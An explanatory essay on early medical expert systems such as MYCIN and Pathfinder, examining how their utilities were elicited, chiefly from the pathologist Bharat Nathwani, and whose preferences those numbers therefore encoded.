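# Whose values medical expert systems encoded: utilities elicited for Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

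## How a medical system combines probabilities and utilities

A medical expert system is a program that gives advice on diagnosis or treatment in a narrow field, at about the level of a specialist. Researchers built the early ones in the 1960s and 1970s for problems such as congenital heart disease, acute kidney failure, abdominal pain and bacterial infection. All of them stored information about which findings go with which diseases, and some also stored numbers for how good or bad each outcome would be. A program that uses both, called a decision-theoretic system, calculates how probable each disease is, weights the values of each option's outcomes by those probabilities, and recommends the option with the best average.

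The numbers for outcomes are called utilities, and they depend on personal judgment. No laboratory can measure how much worse it is to undergo treatment for a cancer one never had than to take a needless course of antibiotics, and people judge this differently. There is an unusually detailed record of where the utilities came from in Pathfinder, a system that researchers at Stanford University and the University of Southern California began in 1983. It helps pathologists, the doctors who diagnose from tissue, tell apart more than 60 diseases of the lymph node. Its utilities came from one man, the pathologist who also supplied most of its medical knowledge.

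Pathfinder's builders wanted utilities because people, including experts, make mistakes when they decide under uncertainty. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) wrote in *Toward Normative Expert Systems* that a program that imitates an expert will "tend to duplicate the errors". They called Pathfinder a normative expert system because its calculations follow a theory of how people ought to decide.

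### MYCIN: advice from rules

The usual contrast is with MYCIN, a program that a Stanford group developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes two main parts, a store of if-then rules and an "inference engine" that chains them together. The engine mostly works backward from a goal, such as identifying the organism behind an infection. It finds the rules whose conclusions bear on that goal, then looks for the data those rules require, prompting the physician when necessary.

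In a typical MYCIN rule, printed in *Details of the Consultation System*, if an unidentified organism stains gram-negative and is rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how far the evidence should lower or raise belief in the conclusion. MYCIN's builders first turned to probability theory for its meaning, but *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* records that they came to reject a purely probabilistic reading.

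A certainty factor encodes a change in belief, so MYCIN needs no starting figure for how common each disease is. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz point out in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991) that the program in effect treats all infections as equally common when it suggests a treatment, although diseases often differ in frequency by many orders of magnitude. Their example is mononucleosis, which is fairly prevalent, and Hodgkin's disease, a rare cancer of the lymphatic system. The two can look alike in a lymph-node biopsy, and when they do, the difference in frequency can matter a great deal.

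MYCIN has no utilities either, but its rules still encode values. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight years old. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, explained that the drug binds in growing bone, that the permanent teeth come in blackened, and that people do not want black teeth. Someone judged that avoiding discoloured teeth mattered more than the benefits of the drug. The rule records only the resulting decision, so a physician cannot use it to find out how grave an infection would have to be before discoloured teeth became acceptable.

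Clancey found that the certainty factors in MYCIN's causal rules also generally mix a judgement of probability with a judgement of cost and benefit. A high number may mean that an organism is a likely cause, that it is dangerous to leave untreated, or both, and nobody can separate the two judgements by looking at the number.

MYCIN's choice of drugs also encoded values. Clancey's *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* describes a procedure that first sorts the drugs for each organism into first, second and third choices. The program then works down a fixed list: one first-choice drug, then two first-choice drugs, then one first-choice and one second-choice, then one first-choice and one third-choice, and so on. It checks each proposal for coverage of the likely organisms, redundant drugs and problems such as allergy or pregnancy, and recommends the first that passes. The order of the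 list reflects a judgement about the relative importance of giving few drugs and giving the best ones. Clancey's group considered formal methods, including Bayesian analysis, but decided against them because it wanted judgements that physicians could supply and would recognise. The decision was reasonable, since the program made acceptable recommendations for a library of more than 100 meningitis patients.

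Rule-based and decision-theoretic systems differ mainly in how visibly they encode preferences. Decision analysts build an explicit model of preferences, which Henrion and colleagues describe as "only implicit or absent" in rule-based systems. One can try to recover the preferences afterwards, and Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1986), in *Using Decision Theory to Justify Heuristics*, did roughly this when they used decision theory to evaluate the merit of a MYCIN rule. In a decision-theoretic system, the utilities are explicit from the start, and anyone with access to the program can read them and disagree with them.

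### Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

Later systems usually store their probabilities in a Bayesian network, which older papers call a belief network. Its nodes are uncertain variables, and its arrows show which variables directly influence others. Each node has a table of probabilities, with one set for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Henrion and colleagues give an example in which a cold or an allergy attack can cause sneezing, and a nearby cat can set off the allergy. If someone sneezes, both causes become more probable. If a cat then appears, the allergy becomes even more probable and the cold becomes less probable, because the allergy would explain the sneeze. These changes follow from ordinary probability theory, without a special rule for this case.

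Leaving arrows out of a Bayesian network reduces the number of probabilities it needs. Allowing for every combination of n diseases would require a probability for each of 2ⁿ combinations, and far more to relate them to findings. To avoid this, the first probabilistic programs were built on the assumptions that a patient has exactly one disease and that, once the disease is fixed, no finding makes any other more or less likely. The first probabilistic version of Pathfinder used both assumptions. Assuming one disease works well enough for lymph nodes, but some findings are related even when the disease is fixed. In certain diseases, abundant follicles (round clusters of cells) in a tissue section greatly raise the chance that the sinuses between them are partly or wholly destroyed. A Bayesian network can include an arrow for that relationship and leave out unnecessary ones. Even so, the version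 of Pathfinder that Heckerman and colleagues describe contains more than 14,000 probabilities, some around one in a million, and an expert's judgement is usually the only source for most such numbers.

A Bayesian network ends with probabilities. It gives no reason to operate or to wait. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and for the value of outcomes, so that it has three main kinds of node:

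- Chance nodes, drawn as ovals, stand for uncertain facts.
- Decision nodes, drawn as rectangles, stand for choices.
- A value node, drawn as a diamond, holds the utility of what results.

The example in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* is a patient with chest pain who may need a coronary bypass. Coronary artery disease, a future heart attack and remaining years of life are chance nodes. The two decisions are whether to take an angiogram (an image of the arteries) and whether to operate. Arrows run from the chest pain and the angiogram result to the decision about surgery, which means that the decision maker will know both before choosing. Arrows from length of life, quality of life and cost enter the value node.

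A multiattribute utility function turns those three quantities into one number by combining a separate score for each, using weights. The analyst lists the things that matter, scores each on a scale whose steps are equally important to the decision maker, and then obtains the weights that trade one against another. Henrion and colleagues warn against leaving out an attribute or counting one twice under two names. They describe the function in the bypass example as expressing the trade-offs of "an individual patient", but the diamond in the diagram could just as well hold a surgeon's or an insurer's weights.

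### Expected utility, with a small case

A utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is to a particular person, on a scale that makes probability-weighted averages comparable. In diagnosis, the options are the diseases that the program might name, and each outcome pairs the disease d that the patient has with the disease k that the program names. The diagnostic utility u(d, k) is the utility of that outcome. Pathfinder covers more than 60 diseases and has a utility for every pair, which makes over 3,600 utilities.

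The expected utility of naming k is the average of these numbers, each weighted by the probability of the disease given what the pathologist has observed:

EU(k) = Σ_d p(d | findings) · u(d, k)

The sign Σ_d means "add up over every disease d". The program computes EU(k) for each k and picks the k with the highest result. Decision theorists call this the principle of maximum expected utility.

Heckerman and colleagues describe a case in which a pathologist, after studying the tissue, gives mononucleosis a probability of 0.9 and Hodgkin's disease 0.1. Mononucleosis is a benign infection, while Hodgkin's disease is malignant. Treatment for Hodgkin's disease is highly invasive, but delaying it lowers the chance of long-term survival. Heckerman and colleagues give no utilities for this case, so the four in the table are invented for illustration.

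| | Program names mononucleosis | Program names Hodgkin's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has mononucleosis (probability 0.9) | 1 | 0.95 |
| Patient has Hodgkin's disease (probability 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Expected utility | 0.92 | 0.935 |

The best outcome, a correctly diagnosed case of mononucleosis, has a utility of 1 because the infection is mild. A correctly diagnosed case of Hodgkin's disease has a utility of only 0.80, because the patient still has cancer. This patient has a 0.9 probability of mononucleosis and a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease. The expected utility of diagnosing Hodgkin's disease is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.935, and that of diagnosing mononucleosis is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.92. Hodgkin's disease is therefore the better diagnosis to act on for this patient, even though it is less likely.

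The system favors a diagnosis of Hodgkin's disease, even though mononucleosis is nine times as likely, because missing Hodgkin's disease would be twelve times as bad for this patient (a utility loss of 0.60) as mistaking mononucleosis for it (a loss of 0.05). The same tissue could reasonably lead to the opposite advice for a patient who minded needless cancer treatment more.

A diagnostic program that simply names the most probable disease also relies on utilities. If every correct diagnosis has a utility of 1 and every wrong one has a utility of 0, the formula reduces to EU(k) = p(k | findings), so the disease with the highest expected utility is the most probable one. Under these utilities, missing a cancer is exactly as bad as overtreating an infection, which hardly any patient would accept.

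The feeling is partly justified, though. When the program in this example prints "Hodgkin's disease", it is recommending a course of action, but a surgeon could easily read the words as the probable diagnosis. The program needs to show the probability of 0.1 with the recommendation.

### How to obtain a utility

Elicitation is the business of obtaining probabilities or utilities by questioning a person. For utilities there are four common methods.

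In the standard gamble, a person imagines having a health condition permanently and being offered a pill that would either restore full health or kill them at once and without pain. They then state the highest chance of death they would accept. Someone whose limit is 5 per cent gives the condition a utility of 0.95, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Pathfinder's builders asked their expert a question of this kind about the serious outcomes.

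In a time trade-off, a person imagines having ten years to live with the condition and says how many years in full health would be just as good, with no gamble involved. An answer of eight years gives a utility of 0.8. The answer also depends partly on how much the person cares about years far in the future, whatever the condition.

A rating scale is the quickest way to elicit utilities. People mark where a condition belongs on a line from 0, for death, to 100, for full health. They find this easy, but they don't have to give anything up, so nothing ties distances on the line to the choices they would make. Expected utility requires that connection.

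In the willingness-to-pay method, an analyst asks how much a person would pay to avoid an outcome, such as two weeks of antibiotics. This works for minor outcomes, where a question about risking one's life would sound absurd. The answers depend on wealth, and they become unreliable when an analyst extends them to grave outcomes. Heckerman and colleagues observe that if a man would accept a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death for $1,000, and the price rises in proportion to the risk, he should agree to be killed for $10 million. Pathfinder's builders used prices only for minor outcomes and converted them into small chances of death.

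One person may give different numbers under the four methods, or even when asked twice under the same method. This is partly because most people who answer have never been in the health state they are asked to value. A healthy person who rates life after chemotherapy at 0.8 is guessing how he or she would value it as a patient.

### What the axioms guarantee

Averaging utilities over chances is not the only conceivable way to decide, and the standard argument for it comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. They started from conditions on one person's preferences among gambles:

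- Completeness: faced with any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then some mixture of chances of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble with some chance of A is better than the same gamble with B put in A's place.

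They proved that a person who meets all four axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. Each outcome can be given a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. Continuity makes the standard gamble possible, because the person must name the mixture of full health and death that they consider equal to the health condition.

Utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Decision Analysis & Decision Support*, a set of teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, includes a program for acute kidney failure that assigns 5,000 to improving after treatment, −2,500 to staying the same and −5,000 to getting worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the middle value becomes 0.25. Accepting these figures therefore means judging that staying the same is exactly as good as a 25% chance of improving and a 75% chance of getting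 worse. If a doctor disagrees, the figures are not that doctor's utilities.

The theorem guarantees consistency with one person's preferences. It does not show that people meet its conditions, and Henrion and colleagues cite a large body of psychological research that found systematic departures from them. They see these departures as a reason to use the theory, just as people find calculators useful because they are bad at mental arithmetic. The comparison seems to me only half right for utilities, because a calculator does not correct the numbers entered into it. If people are unreliable in judging gambles, their answers to a standard gamble will be unreliable too, and the program will not fix them by combining them correctly.

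The axioms also don't settle whose preferences to use. Albert (1978), in *Decision Theory in Medicine*, sorts decision theories by whether they concern individuals or groups, and by whether they describe how people decide or prescribe how they should. These programs use expected utility to prescribe for an individual, but a medical decision involves several people. The patient lives with the outcome, the physician recommends a treatment, and someone else often pays. Each of them could satisfy every axiom and still want a different treatment. Averaging their utilities requires a further assumption, because each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, and the theorem provides no way to align the scales.

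The theorem takes the probabilities as given, so they can come from a pathologist while the utilities come from the patient. Heckerman and colleagues favour this arrangement in principle. They see the pathologist as only a provider of information and think a diagnostic program should use the patient's utilities.

### Three questions to keep apart

The question "Does the system have the right values?" combines three separate questions, and evidence that answers one may be irrelevant to the others.

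Programs often only approximately maximize the utilities their builders supplied. Choosing which tests to run first is harder than choosing between two diagnoses, because with n possible observations there are more than 2ⁿ strategies to compare. Pathfinder therefore uses the myopic approximation. It calculates the value of information of each single observation, meaning the expected gain in utility from making that observation before deciding, and assumes that a diagnosis will follow immediately. In the case above, a perfect test would raise expected utility from 0.935 to 0.98 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.80), so it is worth up to 0.045. The approximation goes wrong when two tests are worth doing together but neither is worth doing alone. Its inventors, Gorry and Barnett, found no significant loss of accuracy in their program for congenital heart disease. Heckerman and colleagues had not yet run a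 similar experiment on Pathfinder, and could report only that their expert was almost always impressed by the questions it produced.

Checking whether the utilities faithfully record somebody's preferences requires going back to that person and asking the same question on another day, or a different question about the same outcome. A small error can change the recommendation. If the patient in the example had meant 0.93 where the table has 0.95, naming mononucleosis would have had the highest expected utility. Inspecting the software would not reveal the mistake, because the program would be calculating correctly from the wrong number.

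Calculation cannot show whether the person who supplied the utilities was the right one to ask. An expert who answers for himself may describe his own preferences very accurately, but a frightened nineteen-year-old patient may want something quite different. If he tries to answer for the patient, he is making a proxy judgement, an estimate of someone else's utilities, and he may be wrong. Agreement among doctors is least informative on this question. Pathologists who endorse a program's diagnosis may share not only its expert's knowledge of lymph nodes but also his attitude to needless treatment, and nobody has asked the patient how they feel about it.

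## How Pathfinder's utilities were obtained from its expert

Pathfinder's builders thought that a diagnostic program should use the patient's utilities, but they took the program's utilities from their own expert. They explained both choices in print and described the questions they asked him, so a reader can trace most of the steps from his answers to the numbers in the program.

### The project and its expert

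The Stanford researchers were David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and Larry Fagan, and their expert was Bharat Nathwani, a lymph-node pathologist at the University of Southern California. General pathologists needed help diagnosing lymph-node diseases. Heckerman and colleagues cite a study of almost 9,000 malignant lymphomas in which specialists had to change as many as 65 per cent of the general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases.

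Pathfinder covers 25 benign diseases, 9 Hodgkin's lymphomas, 18 non-Hodgkin's lymphomas and 10 cancers that have spread to the lymph node from elsewhere. It includes more than 100 features visible under a microscope and about 30 clinical and laboratory findings. The pathologist enters a few findings, and the program lists the diseases still possible, with their probabilities, and suggests what to look at next. In one consultation that its builders published, the follicles filled more than 90 per cent of the tissue, lay back to back and showed prominent polarity, and monocytoid cells were prominent. Those four findings left only one disease on the list, the early phase of AIDS.

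Nathwani's reactions guided the early work. The first version used if-then rules, and it frustrated him because it applied them in a fixed order and asked many questions that could not distinguish between the diseases still under consideration. A later version combined evidence using the Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability, and he was satisfied with its accuracy. The builders then switched the program to probability without telling him, and after several cases he exclaimed that the diagnoses had improved significantly. A commercial version, Intellipath, went on sale in 1988.

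The builders questioned only Nathwani about the utilities, but they brought in three more specialists, Costan Berard, Jerome Burke and Ronald Dorfman, to help define the features. Pathologists used the same words differently. One expert called Sternberg-Reed cells, the abnormal cells typical of Hodgkin's disease, "rare" when any 4-square-centimetre section contained one to five of them, and another when it contained one to ten. The four experts argued over such differences, and Nathwani decided when they could not agree.

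Early versions of Pathfinder had no utilities and picked the next question by how much information it would yield, which amounts to treating every disease as equally serious and every test as equally expensive. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1989), in *Update on the Pathfinder Project*, called this assumption highly inaccurate for lymph nodes. If a pathologist mistakes a viral infection for cat-scratch disease, which antibiotics cure, the patient takes unnecessary antibiotics for several weeks. Immediate treatment of Hodgkin's disease, however, gave a 90 per cent chance of cure, and if the pathologist mistook the disease for a viral infection, that chance could fall below 20 per cent by the time the patient came back with major symptoms.

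### Why the utilities should be the patient's

The findings usually leave several diseases possible, and somebody has to choose which one to act on. Heckerman and colleagues therefore treat naming a disease as a decision that depends on the decision maker's preferences. They see the pathologist as only a provider of information, so the decision maker is the patient. The utilities should cover the patient's life expectancy, the pain of the disease and its treatment, the distress to the patient and the family, and the cost.

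Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, support the argument with the example of a patient who may have either mononucleosis or Hodgkin's disease. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy would probably leave this patient sterile and raise the risk of other cancers, and patients may differ greatly in how they feel about such harms. Their own study scored Pathfinder with Nathwani's utilities, and they accept that the scores are meaningful to an individual only to the extent that those utilities match the individual's own.

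Pathfinder's builders knew that the pathologist does decide in practice, because he writes down one disease and the surgeon acts on it. They wanted pathologists to start reporting probabilities instead, and they did not allow Pathfinder to recommend diagnoses. Their argument is therefore about how the work should be divided. On their view, a pathologist who still writes "the patient has disease x" is making a choice that belongs to someone else.

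Heckerman and colleagues acknowledge that, if the argument is right, the utilities of every patient whose tissue is examined should be elicited, but they say this would be "extremely time consuming and expensive". They instead used the utilities of "one representative patient", who was Nathwani, the expert himself. They thought this acceptable because Pathfinder would only suggest what to observe next, and in an informal study those suggestions had depended little on the utilities.

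The only reason Pathfinder's builders gave in 1989 for choosing Nathwani was his familiarity with the diseases and their treatments. This familiarity mattered because people cannot judge how bad it is to miss a case of Hodgkin's disease unless they know what follows, and teaching a layman the consequences of confusing any two of 60 diseases would take a long time. But a pathologist can know the consequences and still feel differently about them from most patients. The builders' description of the utility model offers no evidence that Nathwani's preferences were typical of people with diseased lymph nodes.

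### A price for small risks of death

Pathfinder's utilities had to place trivial and lethal outcomes on one scale, because doctors often weigh a large chance of a small loss against a small chance of a large one. Its builders give the example of a patient whose probability of syphilis is only 0.001. Antibiotics may still be the better choice, since untreated syphilis is so much worse than a course of tablets, but nobody can work that out unless both harms are measured in the same unit.

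The standard gamble works only for grave outcomes, and a price that stays proportional to the risk of death implies that a person would agree to be killed for a fixed sum, such as $10 million. To solve this, Pathfinder's builders turned to a model for trading money against risks of death, which Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, had published in 1980.

Howard's model gives the amount a person would pay to avoid a chance of death and the amount they would want for accepting one. For small chances, typically below 1 in 1,000, both amounts equal the chance multiplied by a constant called the small-risk value of life. For larger chances the amounts are no longer proportional to the chance, and beyond a certain probability no sum of money would persuade the person to accept the risk.

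A simplified version of the reasoning shows how both things can be true of one person. Let death have a utility of 0, and let u(w) be the utility of being alive with wealth w. Someone who accepts a probability p of death for a payment x breaks even when

(1 − p) · u(w + x) = u(w)

Each extra dollar adds less to a life than the one before, so suppose u levels off below a ceiling of 1. If this person's life at present wealth has a utility of 0.9, no payment can make up for a risk of death above 0.1, because even unlimited wealth would leave the left-hand side below 0.9. He would therefore refuse certain death for $10 million or any other sum.

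For a very small p, the payment that solves the equation is close to p · u(w)/u′(w), where u′(w) is the utility of one more dollar. Doubling the risk therefore doubles the payment. The ratio u(w)/u′(w) is the small-risk value of life, a rate for trading small risks for money. It depends on wealth, since an extra dollar adds less utility for a rich person, which makes u′(w) smaller and the price of risk higher.

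Howard's own version requires more information from the person whose life is being valued. Heckerman and Nathwani list the inputs to a simple form of it: how he trades spending during his life against the length of it, the interest rate at which he can turn cash into future income, and his attitude to risk. This form also assumes that he is not suicidal and does not care how his legacy affects other people. An analyst could calculate the small-risk value of life from these answers. Pathfinder's builders instead asked Nathwani for the value directly, which they say was not difficult.

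The builders asked Nathwani what he would pay to avoid chances of death ranging from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000. The median value of life in his answers was $20 million, in 1988 dollars. For small risks, the builders expressed this as $20 per micromort, Howard's unit for a one-in-a-million chance of death. Howard (1989), in *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis*, wrote that motor vehicles exposed people to about 270 micromorts a year. At his stated price, Nathwani should have been willing to pay about $5,400 a year to eliminate that risk.

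A weakness of the questions is that every risk the builders report asking about was 1 in 1,000 or higher, while the amount people will pay to avoid a risk of death is typically proportional to the risk only below that level. A value of $20 million implies paying $20,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death and $1 million to avoid a 1-in-20 chance. People can't pay more than they have or can borrow, so most people's offers should level off well before the top of this range, but Nathwani's stayed proportional to the risk to within a factor of 2.

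The builders took this as a sign of consistency. It could also mean that the expert was very wealthy, or that he had settled on a rate and multiplied by it without considering where the money would come from. If his offers for the larger risks leveled off slightly, $20 million is too low for the small ones. His individual answers might settle the matter, but the published accounts give only the range, the median and the factor of 2.

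### Minor outcomes in dollars, major ones by a pill

With the price fixed, the builders could turn answers in dollars into utilities. For minor outcomes they asked Nathwani questions such as how much he would pay to avoid taking antibiotics for two weeks. Heckerman and colleagues work through an answer of $100. At $20 per micromort, $100 buys off 5 micromorts, so having to take the antibiotics is as bad as a 5-in-a-million chance of immediate death. Its utility is therefore

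1 − 0.000005 = 0.999995

The smallest risk in the earlier questions, 1 in 1,000, is 200 times as large as the 5 micromorts in this example. The conversion therefore assumes that Nathwani's price still holds at risks far smaller than any the builders report asking him about. Howard's model supports that step if the price was right at 1 in 1,000, but it cannot correct an error in that price.

For major outcomes, the builders used the standard gamble instead of monetary values. Nathwani imagined that he had Hodgkin's disease and that a pathologist had misdiagnosed it as mononucleosis. He then named the highest chance of death, p, that he would accept from a pill that would otherwise cure him. The utility of the outcome was 1 − p.

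The common scale makes it possible to compare the harms of treatment and disease, as the syphilis case shows. Suppose that the probability of syphilis is 1 in 1,000, and that antibiotics would prevent all the harm of the disease but are as bad for the patient as a 5-in-a-million chance of death (5 micromorts). Let L be the chance of death that the patient would accept to escape untreated syphilis. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.001 × L, so treatment is better when 0.001 × L exceeds 0.000005, or when L is above 0.005. A patient who would accept more than a 1-in-200 chance of death to escape untreated syphilis should therefore take the antibiotics.

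The answers to the pill question mix medical fact with personal value. Based on cure rates alone, a man who cared only about eventually being cured would accept a risk of about 0.1 to escape Hodgkin's disease that doctors treat at once, and about 0.8 to escape a case that they miss. A real person would also consider pain, fear, sterility and the timing of death, so his answers would differ from those figures, and the difference would reflect his personal values. Pathfinder stores only the combined number. Clancey found a similar mixture in MYCIN's certainty factors. Pathfinder does separate the probability of each disease from its utility, but the utility still includes the prognosis. When treatment improves, the stored utility becomes wrong even if the values of the person who gave it have not changed.

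Nathwani also had to express every harm as a chance of death, including harms that leave the patient alive. Howard's *On Fates Comparable to Death* (1984) had already extended his approach to extreme lifelong disability by adding a second measure, microdisability values, for people who face such risks. Pathfinder's scale has no such unit, so it includes the prospect of sterility after chemotherapy only as part of the risk of death that Nathwani would have accepted to avoid the whole situation.

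### Sixty hours of questions

Pathfinder's 3,600 or so utilities were too many to ask one person about separately. Heckerman and Nathwani describe two steps that shortened the work.

First, Nathwani sorted the diseases into 36 groups by treatment and prognosis, so that diseases in the same group shared both. Confusing two diseases within a group makes no difference to the patient's care, so one answer could serve for the whole group. That left 36 × 36 = 1,296 pairs of groups.

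Then the builders broke many of the remaining utilities into parts that Nathwani could judge separately. These included how bad a disease is when treated correctly, the harm of delaying the right treatment, and the harm of giving a treatment to someone without the disease. The utility for a missed case of Hodgkin's disease, for example, combined the badness of the treated disease with the harm of delay. Once Nathwani had judged the harm of needless chemotherapy, the builders could reuse the answer for every benign disease that a pathologist might mistake for a cancer treated that way. This cut the number of direct questions from 1,296 to fewer than 260, not counting the questions about the parts.

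The saving depends on the parts being independent. It seems safe to assume that a course of antibiotics is equally unpleasant whichever infection the patient was wrongly thought to have. The assumption is less safe for chemotherapy, because a patient may find it worse to have gone through it when they had only a trivial infection than when they had some other serious illness.

Even with these savings, the utility model took about 60 hours. The network for the more elaborate version of Pathfinder took about 85 hours, but Nathwani supplied 13,736 probabilities for it, so each utility took far longer to obtain, on average, than each probability. Another person could reuse the grouping, which depends on medicine, but an ordinary hospital could not spend even a few hours on questions for each biopsy. The builders therefore had a convincing practical reason to use one person's utilities, though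 they still had to decide whose to use.

### What imagining the disease could remove

Heckerman and Nathwani say that Nathwani's first preferences differed from those of a typical patient because he was an expert. Experts like to distinguish between diseases that have the same treatment and prognosis, because fine distinctions help research into new treatments. They also worry about being embarrassed professionally or sued when they get a diagnosis wrong. To remove these biases, Nathwani gave his utilities while imagining that he had each disease himself, answering questions of the form "How undesirable would it be if you had this disease and received that diagnosis?"

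Asking the expert to imagine himself as the patient is a good remedy for concerns about embarrassment and liability, because a patient with Hodgkin's disease has no reason to care about the reputation of the pathologist who missed it or about a lawsuit that might follow. But the remedy depends on how completely an expert can set aside his professional concerns while answering, and the builders do not report how his answers changed when he tried.

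Grouping the diseases was a firmer safeguard against experts' interest in fine distinctions. Each of the 36 groups holds diseases with the same treatment and prognosis, so a mistake within a group does not lower the patient's utility in the model, whatever an expert thinks of it. Excluding that interest was itself a judgement about values. Experts who want the finer diagnosis are often thinking of future patients, who may benefit from the research. A program that advises one patient can reasonably leave future patients out, but some patients would want them to count.

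Some indirect evidence suggests that Nathwani judged differently in his two roles. In the evaluation on 53 recorded cases, his direct ratings as an expert separated two versions of Pathfinder more clearly than the scores based on his utilities did. Heckerman and Nathwani attributed this to experts being "hypersensitive to errors in diagnosis", whether or not the errors matter to the patient. However, a rating can change with any shift in the probabilities, while the utility score changes only when the program's best diagnosis does, so the ratings would probably have been more sensitive even if Nathwani had no professional motives.

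The expert's answers still depended on his own circumstances, because he imagined having Hodgkin's disease at his own age, with his own income, family and attitude to risk. The sterility that follows chemotherapy may hardly affect the answer of a man who has all the children he wants, but a patient of twenty may dread it more than anything else in the treatment. A cautious person will also name a smaller p for the pill than a bold one, even if they agree completely about what living with the disease would involve.

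Nathwani's work may also have limited what he could imagine. Pathologists diagnose mainly by examining tissue, and other doctors treat the patient. He knew what chemotherapy does, but his job would not have required him to spend time with people going through it.

The builders asked Nathwani for his own preferences rather than a proxy judgement of what patients would prefer. This has some merit, because clinicians often guess patients' preferences badly. But the builders later let his answers stand for a patient's, which was itself a proxy judgement, and they asked no one to make it carefully.

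### Nathwani's price beside other people's

The value of $20 per micromort can be compared with figures for other people from the same year. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (Gillette and Hopkins, 1988), a report for a federal advisory body called the Administrative Conference of the United States, collected the values that officials used when they weighed the cost of a safety rule against the deaths it would prevent. The table gives each value per life and its price per micromort, which is the same figure divided by a million.

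| Source of the value | Dollars per life | Dollars per micromort |
|---|---|---|
| Nathwani | 20 million | 20 |
| Federal agencies with explicit values, recent convergence | 1–2 million | 1–2 |
| Staff of the Environmental Protection Agency | 0.4–7 million | 0.40–7 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by one calculation | 7.4 million | 7.40 |
| Recent reviews of valuation studies | 1.6–8.5 million | 1.60–8.50 |

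Nathwani's price was 10 to 20 times the figure the agencies were converging on, and more than twice the top of the range in the reviews. The official figures are not necessarily correct. Gillette and Hopkins quote an Environmental Protection Agency official who told Congress that the agency's $1 million was "in essence an arbitrary figure". Agencies also choose a value for a whole population, while Nathwani was speaking for himself about imaginary payments. Still, a gap this large makes it hard to think of him as representative in how he trades money against risk.

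Howard's procedure sets the price of a micromort by what each patient is willing to pay, and he supplies curves for estimating it from the patient's sex, age and economic situation. He illustrates the procedure with a woman who faces an X-ray examination of the arteries in her head. Pathfinder's builders used his unit and his model but applied one man's price to every patient.

Whether the high price distorts the utilities depends on what else differs between Nathwani and the patient. If a patient would also pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics but values a micromort at $2, the antibiotics are equivalent to a risk of 50 micromorts for her, instead of 5. In the syphilis case, L would then have to exceed 0.05 before treatment was worthwhile, ten times the earlier threshold. But a poorer patient might pay only $10 to avoid the same tablets, which at $2 per micromort is again equivalent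 to 5 micromorts, so the utility is the same as Nathwani's. Differences in wealth can cancel out because they affect how much a person would pay to avoid both the nuisance and the risk.

The cost of tests does not cancel out, because the laboratory charges the same amount whoever the patient is. The builders measured this cost in dollars and converted it into chances of death, as they did with the minor outcomes. A $200 laboratory test therefore counts as 10 micromorts at Nathwani's price of $20 per micromort, and as 100 at $2. With Nathwani's price in the program, an expensive test is worth recommending for a tenth of the benefit it would need to bring a patient who values a micromort at $2. If an insurer pays, neither price is obviously the right one.

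Heckerman and Nathwani mention one more gap between Nathwani and a patient in a footnote. The $20 applied to him when he was healthy, and they used it as an approximation for when he was ill. *Health Risk and the Value of Life*, an economic analysis, describes two opposite effects of a new cancer diagnosis on what a person would pay to reduce a risk of death. She has less life left to protect, which lowers the amount, but she also has less time to spend her savings, which raises it. A healthy man imagining the diagnosis would have to judge the size of both effects to know even whether his price should go up or down.

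## Whose values other systems recorded

Pathfinder took its utilities from the doctor who supplied its medical knowledge. A group at MIT had done the same more than a decade earlier, when it questioned a kidney specialist for a program on acute renal failure, the sudden loss of kidney function. A hospital system called HELP based its utilities on the patient's salary instead, and a system for newborn babies in Madrid took them from both doctors and parents. Whose values a program contains depends on who answered the questions, who chose which outcomes to ask about, and who decided how much each outcome should count against the others, and these were sometimes different people.

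### A kidney specialist's choices among lotteries

The MIT group had first tried its method on bone tumours and congenital heart disease, where utilities hardly mattered. Gorry (1972) explains in *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making Project* that the tests for those conditions were so cheap that it made little difference how many a doctor ordered. The group also left out treatment because no doctors were available to help define the treatments and their consequences. Acute renal failure was a harder case because it threatens the patient's life and a badly chosen test can add to the illness.

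The program's probabilities and utilities for kidney failure covered fifteen diseases and were all based on expert opinion. Gorry describes the utilities as "the subjective preferences of an expert". The utility of a test had to account for its pain, price, risk to the patient and use of skilled staff time. The patient feels the pain and runs the risk, but the hospital supplies the staff, and an insurer may pay the bill. By giving each test a single number, the specialist also set how much each of these parties counted, and nobody can recover his separate judgements from that number.

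Betaque and Gorry (1971) put the decision model into a working program in *Automating Judgmental Decision Making for a Serious Medical Problem*, and Gorry outlines how the group obtained the preferences. The specialist repeatedly chose between a guaranteed event, such as curing the patient with a particular operation, and a lottery that produced one stated event with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. These choices put tests, treatments and their consequences on one scale.

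This is close to the standard gamble, but Nathwani imagined having the disease himself, while the kidney specialist in Gorry's example chooses what will happen to "the patient". The specialist's answers could therefore express his own preferences as the treating doctor or his estimate of what a patient would want. Gorry does not separate the two, though they can differ. A doctor may especially dislike a bad result that follows from a test he ordered, while the patient may care only about the result.

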